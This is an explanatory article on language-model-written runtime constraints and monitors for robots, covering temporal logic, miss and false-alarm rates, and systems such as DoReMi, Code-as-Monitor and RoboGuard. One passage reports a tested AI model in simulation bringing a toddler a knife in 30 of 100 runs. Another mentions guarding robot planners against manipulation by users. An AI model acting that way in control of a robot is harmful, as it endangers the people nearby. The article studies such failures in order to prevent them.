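# Constraints written by language models as runtime checks on robots, and what happens when the constraints are wrong

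## What a runtime check is and why a language model writes it

A runtime check compares what is happening while a robot acts with a condition written beforehand, and stops or corrects the robot if the condition fails. Engineers used to write these conditions by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them, often using the same model that plans the robot's task. The check's reliability then depends on how well the model wrote the condition.

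Robots need runtime checks to catch failures such as a dropped box. A humanoid robot has picked up a box, and its next step is "go to the gray table". If the box falls on the way, a person would turn back at once. The robot walks on to the table empty-handed, because nothing in that step concerns the box, and then has to come back for it. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system built around this case, in which the language model writes "robot holds box" beside the step and a second model keeps checking that condition.

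### Why execution departs from the plan

The usual arrangement splits the work between a planner and a set of skills. The planner is a language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of steps. A skill is a ready-made robot behaviour, such as "pick up X", that carries out one step. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT Astra a library of skills (navigate, pick, place, open a drawer) on a Unitree G1 humanoid and had it tidy a kitchen it had not seen before. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a similar split at Google, where their model plans the steps and hands the movement to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

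A plan in words is usually written as if each skill will succeed. But a grip can slip, a block can land two centimetres off and bring down the stack, or somebody can leave a chair in the way. Stronger planners have not removed the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put frontier models in control of a simulated G1 for ten tasks, such as carrying a box from a table to a shelf. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Success counts don't separate bad plans from bad execution, but putting a dish in a rack is easy to plan, so the dish failures probably came from execution.

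Some systems check for trouble only when a skill has finished, which in the box example means at the table. But Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. When shown a video frame, their model correctly identified which of five levels of progress the task had reached 57.4% of the time.

Checking the plan before the robot moved would not have helped with the box, because there was nothing wrong with the plan. Yet most safety studies of robots run by language models test whether a model can judge an instruction or a plan as safe before the robot acts, according to *LabGuard* (2026). *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared checks before and during execution in simulation. The methods that filtered actions beforehand all did so about equally well. They detected none of the violations that arose during execution, because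 they had already finished running by then. The paper's own runtime watcher detected 61.3% of those violations, which left more than a third undetected.

Good judgement in text does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot they often misread their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not a real-world rate.

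### Constraint, monitor, trace, intervention

A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about the current state or action, such as "holding box". A *constraint* is a condition that an execution must satisfy, and it may take the form of a sentence, a piece of code or a logical formula. All the constraints in force, in a form a machine can check, make up the *specification*. The *monitor* is the program or model that evaluates them while the robot acts, and it works on the *trace*, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one execution. For the dropped box the trace might read:

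{at shelf, holding box} → {walking, holding box} → {walking} → {at table}

The constraint "whenever the robot is walking, it is holding the box" fails at the third position, and a monitor can report the failure there, before the robot reaches the table.

Computer scientists call this technique runtime verification. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) describes it in terms of sets. A property defines the set of valid executions, and the monitor decides whether the current execution belongs to it. Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, contrast it with model checking, which covers every execution a system could produce. Checking one execution at a time is much simpler but gives a weaker guarantee, because a valid run doesn't prove that the next one will be valid.

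Someone also has to connect the monitor to the system. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) lists this instrumentation as a separate step, after writing the property and designing the monitor. In ordinary software, it can be as simple as logging a variable. A robot has no variable that reliably records whether its hand still holds the box, so the monitor needs a camera or a force sensor to check.

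An *intervention* is the system's response to a detected violation. The system may stop the robot, block or modify the next action, or have the planner make a new plan. In *LabGuard*, for example, the monitor blocks a laboratory robot from starting a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (household bleach). Timing matters more for robots than for software because, as Qin and colleagues note, a dropped object or a collision cannot simply be rolled back. A monitor that tests only the resulting state can at best limit the harm, so preventing it requires testing the proposed action.

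### Computing a plan and checking an execution

The word "constraint" has a second use in robotics that is easy to confuse with the first. In an example from *Open-World Task and Motion Planning via Vision-Language Model Generated Constraints* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a robot is told to put a banana near the other fruit. Its planning software can work out grasps and collision-free paths, but it has no definition of "near". So a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, writes a short Python function that returns true when a position for the banana counts as near the fruit. The software then tries out positions and discards those that fail. All of this happens before the arm moves, so the function would not detect the banana later rolling off the table.

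A planning constraint shapes the plan, while a runtime constraint checks the robot's behavior as it carries out the plan, without changing the plan. The same formula can be used for both, but an error in it has different effects in each use. In planning, a wrong constraint produces a wrong plan, which someone may notice. In a runtime monitor, it either fails to flag a real problem or stops the robot for no reason.

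### How engineers made monitors before

Traditionally, an engineer who knows the robot writes the monitor. Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler, in *Reducing Failure Rates of Robotic Systems though Inferred Invariants Monitoring*, explain the problem with this using the example of a small drone that lands on a moving platform. An engineer would probably check that the drone is above the platform and that the platform isn't moving too fast, but could easily forget to check that the platform is level, that nothing else is standing on it, or that only one platform is reporting its position.

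They inferred the conditions from logged messages. The software starts from templates such as "variable ≥ constant" and fits them to the record. If a variable takes the values 1, 1, 2 and 1, the fitted condition is "at least 1"; a later value of −1 loosens it to "at least −1". From 83 successful landings, the software derived 1,059 such invariants over 56 variables, and a monitor restarted the landing whenever one failed. Across seven scenarios, including strong wind and faked position data, the reported success rate rose from 23.8% to 89.4%. But the monitor was conservative, and under normal conditions it lengthened the average successful landing from 35.5 to 62.8 seconds.

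That works for a machine that does one thing many times. But a household robot may hear "put the banana near the other fruit" today and "throw away the cartons that have gone bad" tomorrow, and nobody can log 83 successful runs of a task that a user has just made up. Hand-written lists of conditions have the same trouble with new tasks, although a short list can cover most of the forms that constraints take, at least for robots that mostly move about. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) collects 22 recurring patterns for mobile robots, such as visiting places in order or avoiding one, and these patterns sufficed for 1,154 of 1,251 formal specifications from practice and research. It is much harder to list all the terms that might fill in those patterns, such as "near", "spoiled", "fragile" and "in the way". Language models have that vocabulary, which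 is the main reason to let them write the conditions.

### Always, eventually, until

Many constraints concern order in time, and the usual formal language for them is linear temporal logic (LTL). Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the standard reading: a labelling function assigns to each state of the robot the predicates that are true in it, and a formula is true or false of the resulting sequence. Three operators do most of the work:

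- **Always** (□): the condition is true at every moment. □ ¬parking_lot_2 means that the robot never enters parking lot 2.
- **Eventually** (◇): the condition is true at some moment. ◇ street_5 means that the robot visits street 5 sooner or later.
- **Until** (U): the first condition stays true up to a moment when the second becomes true, and that moment must come. ¬holding_pie U fish_in_fridge means that the robot leaves the pie alone until the fish is in the fridge.

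The pie example comes from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that translates a person's English rules into LTL and blocks actions that would break them. A monitor can evaluate such a formula without keeping the whole trace. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that the monitor is typically an automaton, which updates its state with each observed event. The automaton for the pie rule needs only three states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "satisfied" if the fish goes into the fridge, and moves to "violated" if the robot grabs the pie first.

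Some operators are easier to monitor than others. A monitor can detect a violation of "always" when it happens, but it can never detect a violation of "eventually", because the robot might still visit street 5 later. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) makes the general point that a finite trace cannot properly settle such properties. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", makes the violation detectable. "Until" is stricter than the English sentence "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge", because it also requires the fish to reach the fridge at some point.

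### Five links from a wish to a stop

Between what a person wants and what the robot finally does, a runtime check passes through five links. In the box case they are:

1. *What people want.* The box arrives at the table in one piece, and nobody gets hurt on the way.
2. *The written rule.* "Keep hold of the box while walking."
3. *The machine-checkable constraint.* □ (walking → holding_box)
4. *The sensor reading.* A camera image, plus the answer of a VLM to the question whether the robot is holding the box.
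5. *The intervention.* The robot abandons the walk, and the planner starts again from "pick up the box".

An error can enter at each link. The rule above leaves out part of the wish already, since a robot can keep hold of a box and crush it. Between the rule and the constraint, even experts slip. Menghi and colleagues take the rule that a robot should visit the kitchen and the office in that order, and the formula an expert might well write for it:

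◇ (kitchen ∧ ◇ office)

A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula but breaks the rule. Adding ¬office U kitchen fixes the formula. No syntax checker would flag the first version, and Schön and colleagues likewise point out that machine translation can produce a well-formed formula whose meaning differs from the intended one.

Grounding, the step that ties the words of a constraint to particular objects, places and readings, introduces its own errors. In an example from Yang and colleagues, "fish" becomes salmon and "fridge" becomes freezer, because those are the entries in the system's vocabulary. The speaker may have meant that, or may not have wanted the fish frozen. In the last step, a correct alarm can still trigger a bad response, such as an abrupt stop halfway down a staircase.

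Later links in the chain do not correct errors in earlier ones. If the rule is wrong, a robot with a perfect camera still follows the wrong rule. Published figures also differ in which links they cover. Schön and colleagues measure a translator's accuracy by comparing its formula with a reference formula, so their figure covers the step from rule to constraint but not the camera. A task success rate covers the whole chain, as well as the plan and the skills.

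### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a bad execution that the monitor lets pass. A *false alarm* is an acceptable execution in which it intervenes. Two ratios summarise them:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real violations

Low precision means that the robot keeps stopping for no reason, while low recall means that boxes lying on the floor go unnoticed. Guo and colleagues provide an example with the counts they published for their 2023 detector, the VLM BLIP-2 without extra training. They do not define which answer counts as "positive". In the table, it is interpreted as meaning that the constraint is satisfied, which fits the large numbers in that column.

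| Task | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Correctly let pass | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a box | 22 | 6 | 0 | 140 | 22/22 = 100% | 22/28 = 79% |
| Prepare food | 25 | 8 | 27 | 78 | 25/52 = 48% | 25/33 = 76% |

Recall is almost the same in the two tasks. Every alarm about the box was right, but more than half of the alarms about the food, where the scene held many objects, were wrong.

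Precision also depends on how often violations occur. In the food task, about a quarter of the checks involved a real violation, because the experimenters made the robot drop things. Suppose the same detector were used in a kitchen where only one check in a hundred involved a violation. Out of 10,000 checks, it would catch about 76 of the 100 violations and raise about 2,500 false alarms, for a precision of about 3%.

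These counts cover single checks, whereas a miss or a false alarm in the full sense concerns a whole execution. They also don't measure whether the constraint is the right one. A detector that always correctly answered "is the robot holding the box?" would score 100% on both ratios even if the robot crushed the box.

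## Conditions written along with the plan

The most direct way to get a runtime constraint is to have the planner write it next to the step it applies to. DoReMi, the 2023 system in the dropped-box example, does this. It used GPT-4 or the small open model Vicuna-13B as the planner, and a VLM from the BLIP family to look at the camera images. These models are long outdated, so DoReMi's scores don't show what a monitor could do today, but its design has few parts, which makes it easy to see where a constraint can go wrong.

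### How DoReMi runs one step

The planner receives the instruction, a short description of the scene and the list of skills. It writes the next skill, "go to the gray table", and then, after the word "Constraint:", a condition, "robot holds box". While the robot walks, the system turns the condition into a question and asks the VLM every 0.2 seconds, each time with a new camera image. The robot keeps walking until the VLM answers "no", which aborts the skill. The system then adds to the planner's prompt that the robot is not holding the yellow box, and the planner writes a new list of steps that begins with "pick up the yellow box".

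The VLM does not receive the plan, so one short condition has to convey everything about the purpose of the step. The planner does not receive the image and gets only a yes or no about the scene. But in the prompt that Guo and colleagues print for this case, the planner is also given the fact that the fallen box is next to the robot, which no answer to "is the robot holding the box?" could have supplied.

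In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues used a hand-written table of constraints because they had found those generated by a language model too ambiguous. In the table, finishing "pick X" adds the constraint "robot holding X". Finishing "place X on Y" removes that constraint and adds "X on Y". Starting "go to Y" adds "no obstacle in front". In the 2024 revision, the planner generates the constraints instead.

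The timing of a condition matters as much as its content. If "robot holding X" applied from the start of the pick, the monitor would abort every pick at the first check, because the hand is still empty. If it still applied after the robot had put the box down, every successful delivery would set off an alarm. The wording of the question matters too. For most rows of the table, the answer "no" means a violation, but "no obstacle in front" becomes "Is there any obstacle in the front?", where "yes" means a violation. A program that treated every "no" as a violation would stop the robot on a clear path and let it walk into an obstacle. A person filling in five rows can keep track of these details, but a planner that writes a new condition for every step has to get them right each time.

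### The collapsing tower

The block-stacking example shows constraints piling up over several steps. A simulated arm with a suction gripper has to stack blocks in the order red, green, blue. Under the rules of the hand-written table, the run goes like this:

| Step | Constraints in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| Put red on the base | red on base |
| Put green on red | red on base, green on red |
| Put blue on green | red on base, green on red, blue on green |

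While the arm is adding the blue block, the tower collapses. The detector reports that green is not on red and that blue is not on green. Red is still on the base, so the report doesn't mention its position. The planner reads the two sentences and writes two steps, which are to put green on red and then blue on green.

A system that knows only that the last step failed would instead repeat "put blue on green" and, if that succeeded, might end up with a two-block tower beside the red block. Guo and colleagues compared DoReMi with a baseline of this kind and with Inner Monologue, an earlier system that can replan only when a step has ended. In their tests, Inner Monologue often replanned wrongly because it depended on the VLM's answer at that one moment. DoReMi queries the VLM again a fraction of a second later, so it may detect a collapse in the next image if the first doesn't show it clearly.

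After a violation, the published algorithm requests a new step and updates the set of constraints for that step, but it has no line that removes the constraint that just failed. "Green on red" would therefore still be in force while the arm reached for the fallen green block, and the next check would abort the repair. The working system presumably handled this, since it did rebuild towers. Still, recovery needs a different specification from normal execution, and a person or a model has to write it.

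### What continuous checking gained

Guo and colleagues averaged the arm results over four random seeds with 12 episodes each, so each percentage rests on 48 runs. In the main results of the earlier version, which used hand-written constraints, the hardest stacking condition combined placement errors of up to 3 cm with a 10% chance per second that the arm would drop its block. Without any checks, the robot built the tower in 21% of runs. Repeating failed steps raised that to 33%, replanning after each step to 42%, and DoReMi's continuous checking to 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any checks. Making them continuous added less, but it also cut the average time from 40 to 27 seconds.

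DoReMi's advantage is larger in box carrying. At the highest drop rate, the revised paper reports 94% success for DoReMi and 46% for a baseline that checks only after each step. The earlier version reports 88% and 82% for what appears to be the same task, with a 4% chance of a drop per second. Between the two versions, DoReMi's figure rose by 6 points and the baseline's fell by 36, so the size of the advantage probably depends a good deal on how the experimenters set up the baseline.

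A third task in the earlier version had the humanoid walk forward through a field of unexpected obstacles. At the highest density, the robot got through in 90% of runs with DoReMi, compared with 40% both with no checking and with checking after each step. A check at the end of "go forward" comes too late if the robot has already hit something.

Guo and colleagues also derive what early detection should be worth. Let λ be the rate of drops per second, μ and σ² the mean and variance of the time a step takes, and Δt the detector's reaction time. If drops happen independently, the time saved per step is on average

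λ(μ² + σ²)/2 − λμΔt

The first term is the time lost without a monitor. A step of t seconds has λt drops on average, and each is equally likely to happen at any moment, so it wastes half the step on average. The expected loss is therefore λt²/2, which is averaged over t to give the first term. The second term is the time still lost with a monitor, Δt seconds per drop. For a walk that always takes 20 seconds, with a 2% chance of a drop each second and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the monitor saves 4 − 0.08 = 3.92 seconds. If reacting late always causes failure, as with a chair in the path, the probability of failure without a monitor is 1 − e^(−λt), or 33% for the same numbers.

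The derivation assumes that the detector and the replanning are perfect, so it doesn't account for time lost to false alarms. In the experiments, false alarms slowed the robot slightly. When nobody made it drop the box, it took 24.4 seconds with DoReMi and 23.8 without checks. To limit such interruptions, the earlier version stopped the robot only after four consecutive images, 0.1 seconds apart, showed the same violation. In a still harder stacking condition, with a 15% chance of a drop per second, this raised success from 33% to 44%.

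In food preparation, DoReMi's success depended heavily on the model that reads the constraint. With many objects in view, DoReMi succeeded in only 37% of runs. After Guo and colleagues tuned the VLM on 128 image-text pairs, success rose to 91%. The tuning changed how the VLM answered the questions without improving the constraints.

### Code in place of questions

A yes-or-no question works for "is the robot holding the box?" but less well for "is the pan level?", because the answer depends on an angle that is hard to judge from one picture. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, has the model write a measuring program once per step, and ordinary code does the checking.

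Before each step, GPT-4o receives images from two cameras and writes the next subgoal with two sets of constraints, one for the duration of the step and one for its end. For example, while the robot moves a pan of bread to the stove, the hand must keep holding the handle, the bread must stay in the pan and the pan must stay level. At the end, the pan must be directly above the stove.

A segmentation model called ConSeg then marks the objects or parts that each constraint concerns. The system reduces them to a few 3D points and joins the points into lines or surfaces when the constraint requires it. Two points, one on the bread and one on the pan, are enough to check whether the bread is still in the pan, because the distance between them should stay the same. GPT-4o receives the images again, with these elements numbered, and writes a Python function that takes their positions and returns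 true or false along with a reason. A tracking program then follows the points while the function runs continuously. The system calls GPT-4o again only when the step has ended or failed.

For the level pan, the function measures the angle between the pan's surface and the horizontal. With three tracked points p₁, p₂ and p₃ on the pan, one way to do this is:

n = (p₂ − p₁) × (p₃ − p₁)

tilt = arccos(|n_z| / ‖n‖)

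The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and n_z is its vertical component. In the paper's example, the tolerance is 15 degrees. Suppose p₂ and p₃ are each 20 cm horizontally from p₁, in perpendicular directions. If p₃ is 4 cm higher than the other two points, the tilt is 11.3 degrees and the robot continues. If it is 6 cm higher, the tilt is 16.7 degrees and the robot halts.

The robot halts while the bread is still in the pan. Zhou and colleagues call this proactive detection, whereas reactive detection would catch the failure only after the bread had fallen. DoReMi's obstacle question had the same purpose, but a tolerance on an angle gives much finer control over when to intervene. The function also receives past positions, so it can check whether an object has turned by 180 degrees or moved by 2 cm, which can't be determined from a single image.

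People set the tolerance in advance for common tasks, and the VLM picks it for unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues found the system robust to the choice in common settings and left other conditions to future work. Fifteen degrees seems reasonable for bread, but a pan filled to the brim with soup would spill well before that. A wrong tolerance also doesn't make the function look any less tidy.

Before the step begins, the system runs the function on the current state, tries every branch, and has GPT-4o rewrite the code if anything crashes. A program that measures the wrong angle without crashing still passes this test.

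Some hazards are coverage gaps in the strict sense, because no constraint on the positions of tracked points can express them. Zhou and colleagues name a gripper that pulls a drawer in the wrong direction, so that nothing moves, and a tap left partly open, which a person would notice from the running water or the sound. Other gaps come from the examples in the prompt. For "place the red block on the blue block", the example gives a constraint for the end of the step but "None" for while the step is running. If a model imitates the example, no check runs while the robot sets the block down, and a falling tower is not reported until the step ends.

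### Results with tracked points

Zhou and colleagues ran their own version of the stacking task in simulation, with five seeds of 12 episodes each. To give DoReMi a better chance, they replaced its old VLM and its planner with GPT-4o, which their own system also used. With the worst placement noise, up to 3 cm, Code-as-Monitor built the tower in 63% of runs and DoReMi in 40%. Inner Monologue, which checks only at the end of each step, also reached 40%. In this test, querying the VLM continuously instead of once at the end of each step saved only a few seconds and did not raise the success rate.

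Code-as-Monitor describes a typical mistake by DoReMi. After the robot has placed the green block on the red one and is about to pick up the blue one, DoReMi's VLM wrongly answers that green is no longer on red, and the robot goes back to repeat a step it has already completed. The constraint is right, but the VLM misjudges the scene. Counting was even harder. When the robot had to stop after sweeping half of 40 blocks into an area, give or take four, Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 75% of runs and DoReMi in 17%.

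The measuring approach needs accurate data, though. In a task where the robot places a book upright on a shelf, average success fell from 65% to 40% when Zhou and colleagues removed all but the front camera. Objects hid one another, and GPT-4o sometimes misidentified the numbered elements, taking a surface for a line or a line for a point. DoReMi averaged 37.5% on the same task, so using a single camera removed nearly all of the advantage over asking questions. Replacing ConSeg with a general-purpose method for choosing points lowered success almost as much, to 42.5%, because the chosen points often failed to represent the constraint. Checking that a book is vertical, for example, requires two exact points on its edge.

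### Tea pouring

The most instructive result in the paper concerns a teapot. A simulated robot has to lift the pot, carry it level to a cup and pour. Zhou and colleagues ran the task with no monitor, with DoReMi and with Code-as-Monitor, ten times in each of four conditions. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs:

| Condition | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
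| No disturbance | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Pot tilted forward or back on the way | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pot tilted sideways on the way | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pot pushed level while pouring | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Without any disturbance, the robot succeeded in 50% of runs with Code-as-Monitor, 20% with no monitor and 0% with DoReMi, so using DoReMi was worse than using no monitor.

With no disturbance, both successes came in the ten runs without DoReMi's monitor, but with so few runs, that would happen by chance about one time in four even if the monitor made no difference. The four conditions together give stronger evidence, since 7 of 40 runs succeeded without the monitor and none of 40 succeeded with it. If the monitor made no difference, the chance of all seven successes falling in the unmonitored runs would be below 1%. The monitor therefore seems to have done harm, although the size of the harm is uncertain.

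Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of judging a teapot's tilt from one current image. That explains why the monitor made mistakes, but missed tilts alone can't explain why the robot never succeeded. A monitor that missed every tilt would never intervene, and the robot would still succeed in about two of ten runs. The system must therefore have interrupted pours that would have worked, or sent the robot into worse plans afterwards. False alarms are the likelier explanation, since a monitor that checks several times a second has many chances to raise one. The paper doesn't count misses and false alarms separately, so this is an inference.

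*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a related failure in its tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as runtime monitors. In one task, the robot had to close the lids of a box. Without a view of the box with its lids open, a VLM could not determine whether the robot had closed them, and it simply reported a failure once the time limit had passed. GPT-4o was the most reliable of the three at judging the robot's progress from video. In one set of tests, the VLM monitor and a second detector for erratic movement together caught every failure, but they also raised false alarms in 13% of acceptable runs.

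Two other results in Zhou and colleagues' paper bear on whether the teapot is an exception. In a task where the robot has to close a gap with a rope and then stop, DoReMi succeeded in 58% of runs and Inner Monologue in 68%. Checking more often again did worse than checking less often, though the margins of error overlap. The other result comes from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Averaged over six of them, the robot succeeded in 91.3% of episodes without a monitor and in 88.0% with DoReMi. However, DoReMi's score is exactly 3.3 points lower on all six tasks, and separate measurements hardly ever differ by the same amount six times in a row. It's therefore better not to rely on these numbers, even though 1,000 episodes per task would otherwise make them strong evidence.

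In the RLBench test, Zhou and colleagues also discarded any episode that a monitor flagged as failed and started a new one. Code-as-Monitor's 97.1% is therefore the success rate among the episodes it did not flag, and a monitor could stop the robot needlessly half the time and still score well.

A weak monitor can also be much better than none. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real arm whose controller planned its grasp once, without checking the scene again. When somebody moved the object during the grasp, the robot failed every time without a monitor. It succeeded in 67% to 87% of runs with DoReMi, depending on the type of object, and in 93% to 97% with Code-as-Monitor. False alarms could not lower the success rate here, because it was already zero without a monitor. They can do more harm when a robot often succeeds unaided.

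### Nobody scored the constraints

Both papers mainly measure whether the robot finished its task, and how fast. Users care about task success, but it combines the effects of the plan, the skills, the constraint, the reading of the constraint and the recovery. A wrong constraint may have no effect because the situation where it fails never arises, while the VLM may misread a correct constraint and make it look useless, as in food preparation before the tuning.

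Neither paper reports, even in its appendices, how often the generated constraints were correct. Guo and colleagues score the VLM's answers about whether a constraint was violated. In the stacking experiments of the earlier version, the VLM caught 560 of 588 violations and raised 45 false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 93%. These figures don't measure whether constraints such as "green on red" were correct.

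Zhou and colleagues decided against scoring failure judgements. In their view, a success rate for individual judgements does not apply because their code runs continuously, and no standard exists for scoring warnings about failures that have not happened yet. The second point is a real difficulty for scoring alarms, because if the robot levels the pan at 16 degrees, nobody finds out whether the bread would have slid out. But a person given the task and the list of constraints could still say what is missing, too strict or irrelevant, without running the robot.

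When ConSeg had to mark the part that a constraint was about, such as a handle, its marked area overlapped with the reference area by about 60% on average, against 23% for LISA, the model it builds on. This score measures only how well ConSeg links the words of a constraint to the right part, because ConSeg receives the constraint ready-made. GPT-4o also wrote the constraints in ConSeg's training data. People inspected a sample of the finished annotations and removed bad ones, but the paper does not report how many constraints were wrong.

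### Separate roles for planning and monitoring

By 2026, some systems had split up the work that DoReMi gave to one planner and one VLM. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a single general-purpose VLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in five roles with different prompts and powers. The Planner divides the task into subgoals and writes a success criterion for each. The Executor proposes short movements, such as 12 mm forward. The Monitor watches while the robot moves, the Verifier checks afterwards whether the criterion is met, and a Memory role keeps notes for later planning.

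The Monitor can raise an alarm about a dropped object, a wrong target or a changed scene, but it cannot propose a movement. Its alarm cancels the commands still waiting, and the robot stops at the end of the current short action. The Verifier then checks the scene again, along with measurements from the robot, before the system moves on, retries or asks for a new plan. In DoReMi, a wrong "no" goes straight to the planner as a fact, but here it only causes a pause and a second check, provided that the second check is right.

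Some events can be detected without asking a model. If the gripper's measurements show that it has lost its grasp, they decide the outcome of the attempt before the Verifier answers. This is a more reliable way to check "robot holds box" than asking a model about a picture, at least on a robot whose gripper can measure its grasp.

Under its prompt, the Verifier is "not obliged to agree" with the robot's own account. But the Planner still writes the criterion, so if it misinterprets the task, the Monitor and the Verifier will check for the wrong outcome. All the roles also share one underlying model, and probably many of its blind spots.

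On a physical arm, MotorMind placed named objects correctly in 95% of trials, including trials in which a person moved things during the task. In one trial, the gripper first went to a white bowl instead of a blue cube. The Monitor flagged the mismatch, and the Executor located the cube again and finished the task.

The Monitor's overall contribution is unknown because Li and colleagues never removed it, though they removed other parts one at a time in simulation. Success fell from 66.7% to 36.7% without replanning, to 60.0% without the Verifier, and to zero without the Planner. The percentages fit a test of 30 episodes, and if that is the number, removing the Verifier caused two more failures.

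They did test how well models judge a condition that somebody else has written. Each of 80 questions showed two camera views of a scene along with a subgoal and its success criterion, and the model had to say whether the criterion was met. In September 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was right 65% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, was right 82.5% of the time. Guessing would get about half right if the two answers were equally common.

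The better judge was also much slower, at 8.7 seconds per question compared with 0.28. On the 20-second walk in the earlier calculation, a reaction time of 8.7 seconds would lose most of the time that early detection saves. A robot can use a slow model to confirm that a step is complete, when a delay does little harm. It needs a fast model, a gripper sensor or the kind of code that Code-as-Monitor generates to notice a falling box.

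After an alarm, *VLCP* (2026) has the model rewrite the robot's control program during the task. DoReMi and Code-as-Monitor can retry a step or choose another one, but they leave the failed control program unchanged. Rewriting the program helps when the movement itself was wrong, such as a grasp that always comes in too high. It also makes false alarms riskier, since the model may then rewrite a program that was working.

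*From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean, 2026) departs most sharply from DoReMi by taking the conditions from what the robot has done instead of from the plan. The method starts with camera images of successful runs of a skill, such as picking up a spoon. A VLM describes each moment using a fixed vocabulary of predicates. A language model merges the descriptions, first within each run and then across runs, and turns the result into a graph of the states that the robot should pass through. A monitor can then track the robot's progress through the graph. The method resembles that of Jiang and colleagues, who inferred invariants from logged drone landings, but it produces statements a person can read instead of limits on variables.

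It is also one of the few projects to score the written conditions themselves. Across five everyday skills and two robots, the generated summaries of individual runs mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with reference descriptions, where 1 is the closest possible match. Summaries that a model wrote with little or no evidence from actual runs scored significantly lower. This raises doubts about DoReMi's approach, in which the planner writes the condition before the robot has moved.

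The measure is crude, however, because "the gripper holds the spoon" and "the gripper no longer holds the spoon" are very similar as texts, and a monitor that confused them would be useless. Mitrevski and colleagues do not claim that their graphs are formally correct. They also point out that a limited number of successful runs won't include every acceptable way of doing the task. If the robot always picked up the spoon by its handle, a good grip on the bowl may count as a failure. They therefore want the extracted conditions validated before they are used as general requirements.

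## Safety rules translated into temporal logic

In DoReMi and Code-as-Monitor, a constraint applies to a step or an outcome of one task. But a safety rule such as "Do not harm people" should hold during every step of every task, including tasks nobody foresaw when writing the rule. It is also too vague for a monitor to check, since no sensor measures harm. Several systems therefore use a language model to translate standing rules into formulas about things software can check, such as the robot's actions and the places and objects on its map.

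### How RoboGuard works

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to keep a robot from carrying out harmful plans, whether the planner has made a mistake or a user has manipulated it. A second language model, the guard model, writes the specification. It receives three inputs:

- the safety rules, in English
- the functions the robot can call, such as going to a region
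- the robot's map, in the form of a graph whose nodes are regions and objects and whose edges record how they are connected

The guard model does not receive the user's instructions, so a prompt that manipulates the planner cannot reach the guard directly. In DoReMi, by contrast, one model writes both the step and the condition for checking it.

The guard model first reasons in writing about how each rule applies to what is on the map. It then writes one LTL formula per rule, and RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and":

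φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Ordinary software handles the remaining steps without a language model. It turns φ_safe into an automaton and runs the planner's proposed actions through it. The robot carries out the plan if it passes. If not, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies φ_safe and is otherwise as close as possible to what the user wanted.

The replacement relies on an older method from *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), which starts from a set of formulas that a robot cannot satisfy all at once. Each formula carries a reward, and the algorithm looks for the course of action with the highest total reward without trying every subset of formulas. RoboGuard must satisfy every safety formula and can set aside only the user's wishes.

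*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), the journal version of the RoboGuard paper, describes RoboGuard as running in the robot's control loop, so it can take changes in the map into account. But it checks the robot's proposed actions, not their outcomes, so a robot that drops its box halfway through an approved plan has not violated any formula about its actions.

### A worked example with two regions

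Suppose that a delivery cart works in a corridor and an adjoining storeroom. It can call three functions: goto(region), announce(region), which plays a warning there, and tip_load(region), which empties the cart. The map lists one person, who is in the storeroom. The rules are "do not harm people" and "do not startle people", and the guard model writes:

φ₁ = □ ¬tip_load(storeroom)

φ₂ = ¬goto(storeroom) W announce(storeroom)

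W is the "weak until" operator, which works like "until" except that the second condition never has to come true. So φ₂ forbids the cart from entering the storeroom before announcing itself, but a cart that never enters doesn't have to announce anything.

The automaton for φ₁ ∧ φ₂ has three states. Each row of the table gives the next state after each possible action:

| Current state | goto(storeroom) | announce(storeroom) | tip_load(storeroom) | Any other action |
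|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not announced (start) | Violated | Announced | Violated | Not announced |
| Announced | Announced | Announced | Violated | Announced |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

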